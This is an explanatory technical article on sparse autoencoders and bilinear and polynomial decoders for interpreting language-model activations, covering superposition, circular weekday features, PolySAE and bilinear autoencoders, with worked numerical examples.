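# Bilinear and low-degree polynomial decoders for sparse dictionaries

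## Sparse dictionaries, curved features and the cost of a nonlinear decoder

A sparse dictionary helps researchers study a neural network by rewriting the numbers computed at some layer as a combination of a few parts from a much larger set learned from data. Almost all such dictionaries add the chosen parts together, so anyone can work out what each part contributed. Bilinear and low-degree polynomial decoders also multiply parts together, two or three at a time. Researchers hope these decoders can describe structure that addition handles awkwardly, such as concepts that are arranged in a circle inside the network, while still accounting exactly for every part.

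### Activations and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector of numbers for each token at each layer. Each of these vectors is called an activation, written x. The individual entries of x are often hard to interpret because one entry can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

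Superposition is one explanation for this. A feature is a property of the input, such as "is written in French", and a network may have more features to store than it has dimensions. It can then give each feature its own direction and let the directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed this in small networks built with ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Those networks arranged their features in regular shapes such as triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra.

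*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses colours to show that when feature directions overlap, different mixtures of features can become indistinguishable. It assigns red, green and blue three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so that every mixture becomes a point in the plane. A dark red (one third red and nothing else) then lands on the same point as a salmon (full red, with two thirds each of green and blue). The ambiguity disappears if at most two of the three colours are ever present together, so superposition works when features are sparse.

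Recovering features from an activation can require a nonlinear step, even when the features are sparse and the activation is a weighted sum of them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the smallest case, two on-or-off features stored in one number as h = f₁ − f₂. Applying ReLU to h recovers f₁, and applying it to −h recovers f₂, except when both features are on. If each feature is independently on 1% of the time, this readout explains about 99% of each feature's variance. The best linear readout explains only 50%, however rare the features are.

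The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that activations are plain sums. Shi and colleagues write it as x ≈ Σ ρ_j w_j, where ρ_j is the value of feature j on the current input and w_j is a fixed direction.

### The sparse autoencoder and its linear decoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover such a sum without knowing the features in advance. It computes a code z from the activation and then rebuilds the activation from the code:

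z = TopK(ReLU(Eᵀx + b_enc)), x̂ = b_dec + Dz

The encoder matrix E scores x against many directions, ReLU sets negative scores to zero, and TopK keeps only the k largest. Each entry z_i of the resulting code is a latent. The decoder multiplies each latent by its own column of D, the atom d_i, and sums the results. Training adjusts both matrices and the two bias vectors until x̂ is close to x. Bricken and colleagues encouraged sparsity with a penalty on the size of the code, and trained dictionaries of up to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) used TopK and reached 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4.

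Suppose a toy SAE has two-dimensional activations and three latents, with atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Let E equal D, set the biases to zero and take k = 1. The activation x = (3, 4) scores 3, 4 and 5 against the three atoms. TopK keeps only the 5, so z = (0, 0, 5) and x̂ = 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which is an exact reconstruction from one latent. The activation (3, 3) has a top score of 4.2 and is reconstructed inexactly, as (2.52, 3.36). The training objective penalizes such errors on the activations that actually occur.

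An advantage of the decoder is that latent i always adds z_i d_i, whichever other latents are active. If a later quantity is a linear readout of the activation, rᵀx̂, such as the model's score for one possible next token, latent i contributes z_i(rᵀd_i) to it. The number rᵀd_i depends only on the weights, so a researcher can compute it once and then find the latent's contribution for any input with one multiplication. In the toy example with r = (2, −1), rᵀd₃ = 0.4 and the third latent's value is 5, so its contribution is 2, which is all of rᵀx̂.

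Bricken and colleagues used this shortcut on a latent that responded to Arabic script. They multiplied its atom by the model's output weights and found that the latent raised the scores of tokens used to write Arabic. When they removed the latent's contribution, the model's predictions of Arabic text got worse. The calculation is nearly exact because their model had a single layer. The remaining error comes from layer normalisation, which rescales the vector according to its own spread. In a deeper model, the multiplication covers only the direct path from the atom to the output, because later layers also transform the atom in nonlinear ways.

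### The circle of weekdays

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) separate two claims within the linear representation hypothesis, that an activation is a sparse sum of features and that each feature lies along a line. They dispute only the second. They argue that some features need two or more dimensions and cannot be split further. Latitude and longitude do not qualify if they vary independently, because each could be its own feature. A set of alternatives that never occur together, such as dog breeds, does not qualify either.

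They looked for candidates in trained SAEs for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They expected an SAE to use several similar atoms for one such feature, so they grouped atoms that point in similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and plotted the results in the planes where they varied most. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle, in order. Mistral 7B had circles for days and months. Among 1,000 groups from GPT-2, the three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th on a score for resistance to splitting.

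A pattern in a point cloud could still be idle, so the group tested whether models use the circle. They gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", 49 in all, of which the models answered 31 and 29 correctly. Then they intervened:

1. They fitted a linear map from the five directions of greatest variance in the activation at the weekday's token to a position on a unit circle.
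2. They moved that position to where a different weekday belongs.
3. They replaced everything else in the activation with its average over all prompts, so that no other trace of the original day could influence the answer.
4. They measured how far the model's scores shifted from the old correct answer to the answer for the new day.

In early layers, this edit worked almost as well as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about the other day. The plane the SAE found worked nearly as well as the purpose-built map. At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the new answer outscored the old one by 2.01 points with the SAE's plane and by 2.58 with the purpose-built map.

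That is good evidence that the models read the day from the circle, but Llama-3.1-8B does not appear to do the addition there. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) confirmed that the circle exists at the weekday's token. But the model combines the day with the number of days to add at layer 18, at the last token of the prompt, and no reliable circle appears there until layers 22 to 25. At layer 18 they found ordinary base-10 addition. When they copied the internal state for 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model tended to answer February, the month that 14 wraps round to.

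It is also in doubt whether the circle of weekdays is continuous. Engels and colleagues saw "very early on Monday" shift towards Sunday and "very late" towards Tuesday, as if position on the circle also encoded the time of day. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, found further evidence of continuity. When they moved activations along a curve through the seven days, the model's answers passed smoothly from each day to the next, while moving them in a straight line made the answers jump between days that are not neighbours. But they intervened at layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B, close to the output. When Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, made the same movement at layer 2, the answers changed little near each weekday and rapidly in between. Clock times moved the activation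 by at most 6.3 degrees, whereas neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's guess at an hour by less than 0.02 hours. In ordinary web text, once they had removed the shift that the preceding words cause in all seven days alike, the activations formed seven clusters with little between them.

If the weekday feature is seven separate points, an ordinary SAE can give each point its own atom, and its linear decoder loses nothing. Concepts with a continuous range are a better argument for a nonlinear decoder. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that Llama-3.1-8B represents colours, temperatures and years along curves, and that SAEs spread each curve over many atoms. Gupta and colleagues leave open whether concepts like colour would behave as weekdays do.

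### What a bending decoder costs

A linear decoder can reach every point of a circle because the circle lies in a plane, which a few atoms can cover. However, it cannot restrict its outputs to the circle. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) explains that a linear decoder's outputs fill a flat surface as the code varies, while a nonlinear decoder can trace a curved one. Changing a single latent in an SAE only moves the reconstruction along a straight line.

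A small neural network used as the decoder can represent curved features, but each latent's effect on the output then depends on the other latents. For example, suppose a hidden unit computes ReLU(z₁ + z₂ − 3). Raising z₁ from 0 to 2 leaves the unit's output unchanged if z₂ is 0, raises it by 1 if z₂ is 2, and raises it by 2 if z₂ is 5. With many hidden units, each on or off depending on the whole code, a latent's effect also has no compact formula, because 100 units allow up to 2¹⁰⁰ on-off patterns, each with its own set of slopes. Running the decoder with and without a latent shows its effect, but only for that input.

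Products of low degree are a middle course. A quadratic decoder adds a term for each pair of latents:

x̂ = b + Σ z_i d_i + Σ z_i z_j c_ij (the second sum running over pairs with i ≤ j)

The vectors c_ij are weights, fixed after training like the atoms. A single latent can now represent a curve, since z d + z² c traces a parabola as z varies. The decoder can also give a combination of latents its own meaning. The decoder in *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) includes products of latents up to the third degree. The paper gives the example of "star" and "coffee", which together may need a "Starbucks" direction that neither atom supplies. Bilinear autoencoders instead use products of the activation's own entries.

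The effect of a latent still depends on the other active latents, but that dependence is now a short list of interaction terms. For example, let the atoms be d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0, 1), the interaction vector be c₁₂ = (0.5, −0.5), and the code be z = (2, 3), with no other terms. The atoms contribute (2, 0) and (0, 3), the interaction contributes 6 × (0.5, −0.5) = (3, −3), and the total is (5, 0). Setting latent 1 to zero removes (2, 0) + (3, −3), while setting latent 2 to zero instead removes (0, 3) + (3, −3). Both removals include the interaction term, so dividing the total between the two latents requires a rule for splitting that term.

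The degree has to stay low because the number of terms grows quickly with it. A code with 64 active latents contains 2,016 pairs of different latents, 41,664 triples and 635,376 sets of four. The weights are a bigger problem, since a dictionary of 16,384 latents has about 134 million pairs. Giving each pair its own vector is impractical for most purposes, so practical designs compress the weights, and the terms for describing this compression come from linear algebra.

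### Quadratic forms, eigenvectors and tensors

A quadratic form is an expression xᵀWx, where the symmetric matrix W assigns a weight to every product of two entries of x. If W has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), the form is 2x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + 2x₂², which equals 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 at x = (1, 2). If W is the identity matrix, the form is x₁² + x₂², which is constant on any circle centered at the origin. A linear expression is constant on such a circle only if all its weights are zero.

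An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretch factor. The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) sends (1, 1) to (3, 3) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged, so its eigenvalues are 3 and 1. Eigenvectors let us write a quadratic form as a weighted sum of squares. With u = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and v = (x₁ − x₂)/√2, the form above becomes 3u² + v², which at (1, 2) gives 13.5 + 0.5 = 14 again. This version has no cross term, so we can read off each direction and its strength.

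The quadratic form xᵀWx is linear in the pairwise products of the entries of x, which make up the matrix X = x xᵀ. For x = (1, 2), X has rows (1, 2) and (2, 4). If W has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), multiplying W and X entry by entry and adding the results gives 2 + 2 + 2 + 8 = 14. Because of this linearity, much of the theory of linear dictionaries carries over to quadratic functions of the activation.

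X is a rank-one matrix, meaning it is the product of a single column and a single row. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of rank-one matrices that add up to it; the 2 × 2 identity has rank two. A tensor generalizes a matrix to any number of indices. The quadratic part of a decoder is a tensor with three indices, one for the output entry and two for the latents being multiplied. With two latents and a two-dimensional output, it contains 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 numbers. One such tensor maps (z₁, z₂) to (z₁² − z₂², 2z₁z₂), which doubles the angle of any point on the unit circle.

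CP decomposition writes a tensor as a sum of products of vectors, and the tensor's rank is the fewest terms that suffice. For a quadratic decoder each term can take a simple form, the square of a weighted sum of latents times an output vector. The angle-doubling map needs three:

z₁² (1, −1) + z₂² (−1, −1) + (z₁ + z₂)² (0, 1)

Two terms are not enough, at least with real numbers, so a tensor's rank can exceed the length of each of its sides, which never happens with a matrix. Designers of large decoders try to keep the rank far below what an unrestricted tensor would need. The full quadratic tensor for an activation of 768 entries and a dictionary of 16,384 latents has about 206 billion entries, while a version with 64 terms of the kind above needs about 1.1 million numbers.

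## Three ways to build a polynomial decoder

Polynomial decoders differ mainly in what they multiply. The oldest design multiplies the entries of two separate codes, PolySAE multiplies latents within a single code, and the bilinear autoencoder multiplies entries of the activation. This choice affects the data required, the training method and the kind of object the decoder outputs.

### Two codes, one for style and one for content

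The appearance of a face in a photograph depends on the person and on the lighting. The two factors do not simply add up, because the same lamp casts different shadows on different noses. Tenenbaum and Freeman (1996), in *Separating Style and Content*, gave each factor its own code and multiplied the two codes together. They call one factor style and the other content. Their decoder, the two-factor bilinear decoder, computes each entry of its output as

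x̂_k = Σ D_kij s_i c_j (summed over all i and j)

where s is the style code, c is the content code and k might index the pixels of an image. For any one pair (i, j), the weights D_kij make up a whole basis image, and the decoder mixes these images in the proportions s_i c_j. The output is linear in s while c stays fixed, and linear in c while s stays fixed.

Rotation in the plane is a simple case. Let the content c be a point, the style s a rotation, and x̂ = (s₁c₁ − s₂c₂, s₁c₂ + s₂c₁). The style (1, 0) leaves every point where it is, and the style (0, 1) rotates every point by 90 degrees. This rotation moves (3, 4) to (−4, 3), a shift of (−7, −1), and (1, 0) to (0, 1), a shift of (−1, 1). An additive decoder would add the same shift to both points, so it cannot represent a rotation as one reusable part.

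Fitting is harder because the unknown codes and weights multiply one another. But if any two of D, s and c are known, finding the third is an ordinary least-squares problem. Tenenbaum and Freeman (2000), in *Separating Style and Content with Bilinear Models*, used this to fit the decoder in alternating steps. Their training data were fully labelled and included every content class in every style. They held the content codes fixed and found the style codes that best fit all the data, then did the reverse. Each step uses a singular value decomposition, which gives the best low-rank approximation to a matrix. The procedure usually converged within five rounds, after which they could compute D directly.

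They applied the fitted decoder to images of 23 faces under three lighting conditions, each with 3,840 pixels. The test was a single image of a new face under a new light:

1. They kept D fixed and started from a guess for the face code, such as an average over the training faces.
2. They solved for the lighting code by least squares.
3. They solved for the face code, holding the new lighting code fixed.
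4. They repeated steps 2 and 3 until neither code changed, which took 14 rounds and about 16 seconds on a workstation of the time.

Tenenbaum and Freeman then combined the new face's code with an old lighting code to produce an image of the new face under a familiar light. They judged the results by eye and found the lighting and shadows approximately correct.

They also tried a more flexible version that gives each style a whole matrix A_s instead of a short code, so that x̂ = A_s c. One singular value decomposition fits this version. They used it to classify vowels from seven new speakers. The model adapted to each voice as it classified. It was right 75.8% of the time with labels showing which recordings shared a speaker, and 69.8% without them. The best method that did not adapt to the speaker reached 61.7%.

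The flexibility caused trouble when the model was used to draw missing letters in a new font. The font's style matrix contained 173,280 numbers, and the letters it produced were unrecognisable. Describing the new font as a mixture of five known fonts took only five numbers and made the letters recognisable, but they lost the font's character. The best letters came from a style matrix that a penalty pulled towards the five-number description. Every later polynomial decoder also has to limit how freely its parts can interact.

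Neither version is sparse. Grimes and Rao (2005), in *Bilinear Sparse Coding for Invariant Vision*, added sparsity in order to learn local features, such as short edges, together with their positions. They cut patches of 10 × 10 pixels from natural images and shifted each one by up to three pixels in each direction. The content code was meant to describe what is in the patch, and the style code how far it has moved. Training minimized

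‖x − x̂‖² + α Σ log(1 + c_i²) + β Σ log(1 + s_j²)

where the logarithms push small entries towards zero. In practice, only the content code was reliably sparse. When they compressed the 49 possible shifts into a style code of ten entries, they set β to zero, because ten numbers cannot describe 49 shifts with most of them off.

A product does not determine its factors. In the rotation example, the output (−4, 3) could come from the point (3, 4) and a quarter turn, from the point (6, 8) and the style (0, 0.5), or from the point (−4, 3) and no turn at all. Rescaling also lets training cheat, since shrinking the codes and enlarging D lowers the penalty without changing the output. Grimes and Rao therefore held the variance of the codes near a fixed level. They also made every shifted copy of a patch share one content code, so that the style code had to account for the shift. Updating the weights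 and both codes simultaneously did not converge reliably, so they took turns again:

1. Infer content codes for a batch of 100 unshifted patches.
2. Shift the patches and infer style codes, holding the content codes fixed.
3. Move the stored style code for each shift a little towards the average of the newly inferred ones.
4. Take one gradient step on D.

After about 2,500 rounds, the learned features were mostly short edges that the style code could slide across the patch. In a test with larger patches, shifting the image by up to three pixels changed the content code by less than 2%, while the code of a comparable linear model changed steeply. Averaging the style codes of two neighbouring shifts approximated the shift between them fairly well.

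Both pairs of researchers relied on data in which one factor stays the same while the other varies. A language model's activations are not sorted this way, and it is unclear what the two factors would be. But the formula also works if a single code z replaces both s and c. The output becomes Σ D_kij z_i z_j, in which every latent can interact with every other. It is then quadratic in z, rather than linear in s and c separately, so doubling z quadruples the output.

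### One code multiplied by itself: PolySAE

PolySAE adds this quadratic term, and a cubic one, to an ordinary SAE. The encoder remains the standard one, so each latent still measures how far the activation points in one direction. The decoder of Koromilas and colleagues is

x̂ = b + Az + λ₂ B(z ⊗ z) + λ₃ Γ(z ⊗ z ⊗ z)

Here z ⊗ z is the list of all products of two latents, and z ⊗ z ⊗ z is the list of all products of three. The matrix A holds the ordinary atoms, B holds a vector for each pair, and Γ holds a vector for each triple. The numbers λ₂ and λ₃ are learned too, and setting both to zero turns PolySAE back into an SAE.

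B and Γ would be far too large to store, so the decoder never builds them. It first compresses the code with a matrix U that all three terms share. For GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 entries, the decoder works as follows:

1. Compute p = Uᵀz, which is a list of 768 weighted sums of the latents.
2. Multiply p by a matrix C₁ to get the linear term.
3. Square each of the first 64 entries of p and multiply the squares by a matrix C₂ to get the quadratic term.
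4. Cube the same 64 entries and multiply the cubes by a matrix C₃ to get the cubic term.
5. Add the three terms, weighted by 1, λ₂ and λ₃, to the bias b.

The quadratic term is thus a CP decomposition with 64 terms. Expanding the squares recovers the vector for any pair of latents:

B_ij = Σ U_ir U_jr C₂,r (summed over r from 1 to 64)

where C₂,r is the r-th column of C₂. The product z_i z_j appears twice in z ⊗ z, once in each order, so its full coefficient in the output is 2λ₂B_ij.

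All pairs of latents share the same 64 output vectors, and no pair has weights of its own. Two latents can interact only if both have nonzero weights in the same column of U. The atom of latent i is C₁ times row i of U, so the first 64 numbers in that row affect both what the latent contributes alone and how it combines with every other latent. Koromilas and colleagues chose this sharing so that the interactions would be combinations of the same features that the linear term uses. The drawback is that training cannot adjust one pair without affecting others.

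The decoder's linear, quadratic and cubic ranks are (768, 64, 64) for GPT-2 Small. For the three larger models tested, the quadratic and cubic ranks were 128 and the linear rank was the width of the model, up to 2,304 for Gemma-2-2B. Raising the quadratic and cubic ranks above 64 on GPT-2 Small did not improve reconstruction.

Training also keeps the columns of U orthonormal, meaning that each has length one and is perpendicular to the others. An ordinary gradient step would break this property, so after every step the algorithm restores it with a QR decomposition, which factors U into a matrix Q with orthonormal columns and an upper triangular matrix R. Q becomes the new U. The factorization doesn't determine the sign of each column, so the algorithm picks the signs that make the diagonal of R positive. Otherwise a column could change sign between steps, which would reverse its linear and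 cubic contributions but not its quadratic one.

The stated purpose of orthonormality is to keep the interaction directions distinct and to remove rotational ambiguity, where different weights give the same decoder. It does not remove this ambiguity for every column. The last 704 columns of U feed only the linear term, so rotating them together with the matching columns of C₁ does not change the output. Rotating the first 64 columns generally does change it, because of the squares and cubes. The remaining ambiguity does not affect interpretation, since it leaves every atom and interaction vector unchanged.

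PolySAE adds few parameters to a standard SAE, which has about 25.2 million with 16,384 latents on GPT-2 Small. U is the same size as the decoder matrix it replaces, so the only additions are C₁, C₂, C₃ and the two scalars, which total 688,130 parameters, or 2.7%. C₁ accounts for 589,824 of these, although it does not let the linear term express anything new, since any linear dictionary of this size can be written as C₁Uᵀ. Only 98,304 weights, about 0.4% of the SAE, are used solely for interactions.

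The training loop is otherwise close to that of an SAE:

1. Start with a random orthonormal U, λ₂ = −0.5 and λ₃ = 0.5.
2. Encode a batch of 4,096 activations, keeping the 64 largest latents for each.
3. Decode with the polynomial and measure the squared error.
4. Update all the weights by gradient descent and restore U with the QR step.

An optional setting multiplies each latent's encoder score by the norm of the decoder's output when only that latent is active, with value one. TopK then compares the latents' contributions to the output instead of their raw scores. This comparison would be exact for a linear decoder, but it is approximate here because the output is not proportional to the latent's value and also depends on the other active latents. Training on GPT-2 Small used 300 million tokens. It took 18 minutes longer than training an SAE and used 1.19 GB more GPU memory.

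### Products of the activation's entries: the bilinear autoencoder

Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, put the multiplication in the encoder. Each latent takes two weighted sums of the activation and multiplies them:

z_i = (l_i · x)(r_i · x)

This design adapts gated linear units, a common component of language models, by leaving out the gate's nonlinear function. Each latent z_i is a quadratic form xᵀW_i x, where W_i = l_i r_iᵀ. For example, with l = (1, 0) and r = (0, 1), the latent is the product x₁x₂.

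The decoder then rebuilds the matrix X = x xᵀ of all pairwise products, and not x itself:

X̂ = Σ z_i W_i

The decoder's atoms are the same matrices that define the encoder's latents. Giving the decoder separate weights made almost no difference to reconstruction. Because z_i is linear in X and X̂ is linear in z, the model is a linear autoencoder in product space, with no ReLU or TopK.

Such a model has no trivial way to copy its input, because an activation with 1,024 entries has 524,800 distinct pairwise products, far more than the 8,192 or 16,384 latents in these experiments. By contrast, an SAE has more latents than the activation has entries, so unless it is constrained to be sparse, it could reproduce all activations perfectly without revealing anything about them.

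Working with products discards the overall sign of the activation, because x and −x have the same X. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, regard this as an advantage when a network uses both ends of a line for one concept, since an SAE would need two latents for it. It is a drawback when the two ends mean different things, as in the earlier example of two features stored as h = f₁ − f₂, where h² is 1 whichever feature is on. Products still keep relative signs, so if one direction of the activation is almost always positive, multiplying by it preserves the sign of the other factor, and the latent behaves much like a linear one.

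#### The kernel trick

Building X for every token would be expensive. A training batch of 8,192 tokens with 1,024 entries each would require 8.6 billion products, and as many again for X̂. The training loss needs only the distance between the two matrices, however, and that distance expands into three terms:

‖X̂ − X‖² = ‖X̂‖² − 2⟨X̂, X⟩ + ‖X‖²

The brackets mean multiplying two matrices entry by entry and adding the results. Each term has a short form:

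- ‖X‖² equals (x · x)², the fourth power of the activation's length.
- ⟨X̂, X⟩ equals Σ z_i², because ⟨W_i, X⟩ is z_i by definition.
- ‖X̂‖² equals Σ z_i z_j K_ij, where K_ij = ⟨W_i, W_j⟩ measures how much two atoms overlap.

For atoms of the form l_i r_iᵀ, the overlap K_ij is the product of two dot products, (l_i · l_j)(r_i · r_j). So the loss can be computed from the activation, the code and the matrix K, without X or X̂. The name comes from a standard machine learning method that computes inner products in a very high-dimensional space without constructing the vectors in that space.

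With 8,192 latents, K has 67 million entries, and all the tokens in a batch use the same K. It can also be computed in blocks, so that the whole matrix is never in memory at once. Computing time still grows with the square of the number of latents, which would be a serious problem at the 16 million latents of the largest SAEs. At the scale of these experiments, Dooms and colleagues trained each model in about 15 minutes on one consumer graphics card, using fewer than 20 million tokens.

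#### The Hoyer penalty

Optimizing reconstruction alone would not make the latents interpretable. If the matrices W_i were unrestricted, the best solution would be the same as in principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation. Any rotation of the latents within that solution would reconstruct equally well. The sparsity penalty gives some sets of latents a lower loss than others.

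The usual penalty, on the sum of absolute values, can be lowered by making every latent smaller, and it can produce dead latents that never respond to anything. Dooms and Gauderis instead used the Hoyer density. For one latent with values z_i on the n tokens of a batch, it is

(‖z_i‖₁ / ‖z_i‖₂ − 1) / (√n − 1)

where ‖z_i‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values and ‖z_i‖₂ is the square root of the sum of squares. Suppose the batch has four tokens. Values of (4, 0, 0, 0) give a density of 0, values of (1, 1, 1, 1) give 1, and values of (3, 4, 0, 0) give 7/5 − 1 = 0.4. Multiplying all the values by ten changes none of these, so shrinking a latent gains nothing.

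The loss is the reconstruction error plus α times the average density, where α is 0.1 by default in the 2025 experiments and 0.3 in the 2026 ones. Dooms and colleagues also subtract a learned offset from each latent before computing its density, so a latent can have a low density if it stays near any constant value on most tokens, not only zero.

PolySAE's TopK limits how many latents are active on each token, while the Hoyer penalty limits how many tokens each latent responds to strongly. With the Hoyer penalty, many latents can respond to the same token, and latents are almost never exactly zero, though most of a latent's values can be close to it. For one latent that responds to possessive pronouns such as "their", Dooms and Gauderis found that 99% of 128,000 values were smaller than 0.00002.

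#### Atomic, composite and quadratic versions

A single product of two weighted sums is a limited kind of quadratic form. The 2025 paper therefore included a mixed version, which compresses 16,384 such products into 2,048 combinations. Another variant orders the latents by importance. It requires the first latent alone, the first two, the first three and so on to reconstruct X as well as possible. The same kernel trick applies to both variants.

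Dooms and colleagues developed the mixing further. Their encoder computes h products and then mixes them with a matrix C, so that W_i = Σ C_ij l_j r_jᵀ. The overlaps become K = C(LLᵀ ⊙ RRᵀ)Cᵀ, where L and R hold the vectors l_j and r_j as rows and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Restrictions on C define three versions:

- **Atomic:** C is the identity, so each latent is one product.
- **Composite:** only 0.1% of the entries of C may be nonzero. With 8,192 latents and 16,384 products, this leaves about 16 products per latent on average.
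- **Quadratic:** C is unrestricted, so each latent can mix all the products.

In the composite version, the limit applies to C as a whole, so some latents can use many products and others only one or two. Training tightens the limit gradually over the first half of the run and freezes the choice of nonzero entries for the last fifth. The sparsity of C is separate from that of the code, which changes with every token while C stays fixed after training.

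In the theory behind the atomic version, each latent is a perfect square, (w_i · x)². The trained version is looser, because l_i and r_i can differ. Their product is then a difference of two squares:

(l · x)(r · x) = ¼((l + r) · x)² − ¼((l − r) · x)²

Such a latent already counts as a small composite under the paper's definitions. The quadratic version is not fully general either, because all its latents share 16,384 products, and building every possible W_i would take 524,800.

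### One activation through both sparse designs

PolySAE multiplies latents in the decoder, after the encoder has determined which ones are active. The bilinear autoencoder multiplies entries of the activation in the encoder and decodes linearly into product space.

| | Two-factor bilinear decoder | PolySAE | Bilinear autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factors in each product | One entry from each of two codes | Two or three latents from one code | Two weighted sums of the activation |
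| How one finds the code | Repeated fitting, one code at a time | One pass: linear map, ReLU, TopK | One pass: two linear maps and a product |
| Output as a function of the code | Linear in each code separately | Cubic | Linear |
| Object rebuilt | x | x | X = x xᵀ |
| Grouped or labelled data | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |

Consider a toy PolySAE with two latents and the activation x = (3, 1). The encoder subtracts 1 from the first entry and applies ReLU, which gives the code z = (2, 1). The rows of U are (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and C₁ makes the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1). The quadratic rank is 1, with λ₂ = 0.5 and the output vector (0.5, 0). The example omits the cubic term.

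The linear term is 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (2, 1). For the quadratic term, the first entry of p is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 and its square is 4, so the decoder adds 0.5 × 4 × (0.5, 0) = (1, 0). The total is (3, 1), an exact reconstruction. Expanding the square shows where the extra 1 came from:

0.25 × (0.6z₁ + 0.8z₂)² = 0.09z₁² + 0.24z₁z₂ + 0.16z₂² = 0.36 + 0.48 + 0.16

Only 0.48 of it comes from the interaction between the two latents, and the rest comes from the square of each latent. A rank-one decoder cannot include the product z₁z₂ without these squares. Isolating the product takes at least two terms, whose squares cancel.

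For the same activation, an atomic bilinear autoencoder with latent directions w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (1, 1)/√2 has latents 3² = 9 and (4/√2)² = 8. The target X has rows (9, 3) and (3, 1). The decoder adds 9 times the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0) to 8 times the matrix with rows (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5), so X̂ has rows (13, 4) and (4, 4). The differences from X are 4, 1, 1 and 3, and their squares add up to 27.

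The kernel trick gives the same number without forming either matrix. Each atom's overlap with itself is 1, and the overlap between the two is (w₁ · w₂)² = 0.5. The first term of the loss is therefore 81 + 64 + 2 × 9 × 8 × 0.5 = 217, the second is −2 × (81 + 64) = −290, and the third, the squared size of X, is 10² = 100. They again sum to 27, so the relative error is 27%. Most of the error arises because the overlapping atoms both contribute to the top-left entry. Training would rotate the atoms to reduce such errors on typical activations.

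The two designs react differently to changes in the length of the activation. If x doubles to (6, 2), every latent of the bilinear autoencoder and every entry of X become four times as large, so the relative error stays at 27%. The toy PolySAE produces the code (5, 2) and the output (10.29, 2), whose first coordinate is too large because the quadratic term grows faster than the activation. A trained PolySAE would fit activations of the lengths found in its data, but its output could be far off for much longer ones.

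The two designs compute similar products. When latents 1 and 2 of the toy PolySAE are both active, their product is (x₁ − 1)x₂, which has the same form as an atomic latent (l · x)(r · x) apart from the constant. But PolySAE's two factors must be latents that the linear term also uses, and their product is zero when either latent is off. In the bilinear autoencoder, both factors can be chosen solely for their product.

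Only PolySAE returns an activation that a researcher can put directly back into the network. X̂ is a matrix, and in general it is not the outer product of any vector with itself. The vector whose outer product with itself is closest to X̂ is the leading eigenvector of X̂, scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue. For the toy X̂, this gives roughly (3.56, 1.35) or (−3.56, −1.35), and the code does not determine the sign.

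## Mathematical analysis: which curved features a low-degree decoder can represent

A formula can trace a curve by turning numbers into points, or an equation can describe the curve by holding at every point on it. For example, the formula (cos t, sin t) traces the unit circle, and the equation x₁² + x₂² = 1 describes it. PolySAE traces curves because its decoder turns a code into an activation. Bilinear autoencoders describe them because each latent is a quadratic form whose value is constant along certain curves and surfaces. A tracing formula gives the position of each point on the curve, while an equation can only be used to check whether a given point is on it.

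### What one latent can trace

Suppose only latent i of a PolySAE is active. The decoder of Koromilas and colleagues also multiplies each latent by itself, so the output is

x̂ = b + z_i a_i + λ₂ z_i² B_ii + λ₃ z_i³ Γ_iii

where a_i is the latent's atom, and B_ii and Γ_iii are the vectors for its square and its cube. ReLU keeps z_i from being negative. As z_i grows from zero, the output leaves the bias b in the direction a_i and then follows a cubic curve, which can bend one way and then another and spans up to three dimensions. In an SAE, the same latent would trace a straight ray.

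The decoder's compression restricts these bends. B_ii is a weighted sum of the 64 shared output vectors, with nonnegative weights U_ir². If the 64 vectors are linearly independent, as 64 vectors in 768 dimensions almost always are, the quadratic terms of two latents can never point in exactly opposite directions. The cubic terms have weights U_ir³, which can be positive or negative. Other active latents also change the curve, since their products with z_i add to its linear and quadratic terms. Only the coefficient of z_i³ is the same in every context.

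#### A parabola

Let the activations be the points (t, t²), with t spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best straight line through them runs along the direction of greatest variance, and its mean squared error is the variance in the perpendicular direction. The variances of t and t² are 1/12 and 4/45, and their covariance is 1/12, so the covariance matrix has eigenvalues of about 0.1695 and 0.0027. One latent with a linear decoder therefore leaves a mean squared error of about 0.0027, or 1.6% of the total variance. One latent with a quadratic decoder leaves no error, because the encoder can set z = t from the first coordinate and the decoder can return z(1, 0) + z²(0, 1).

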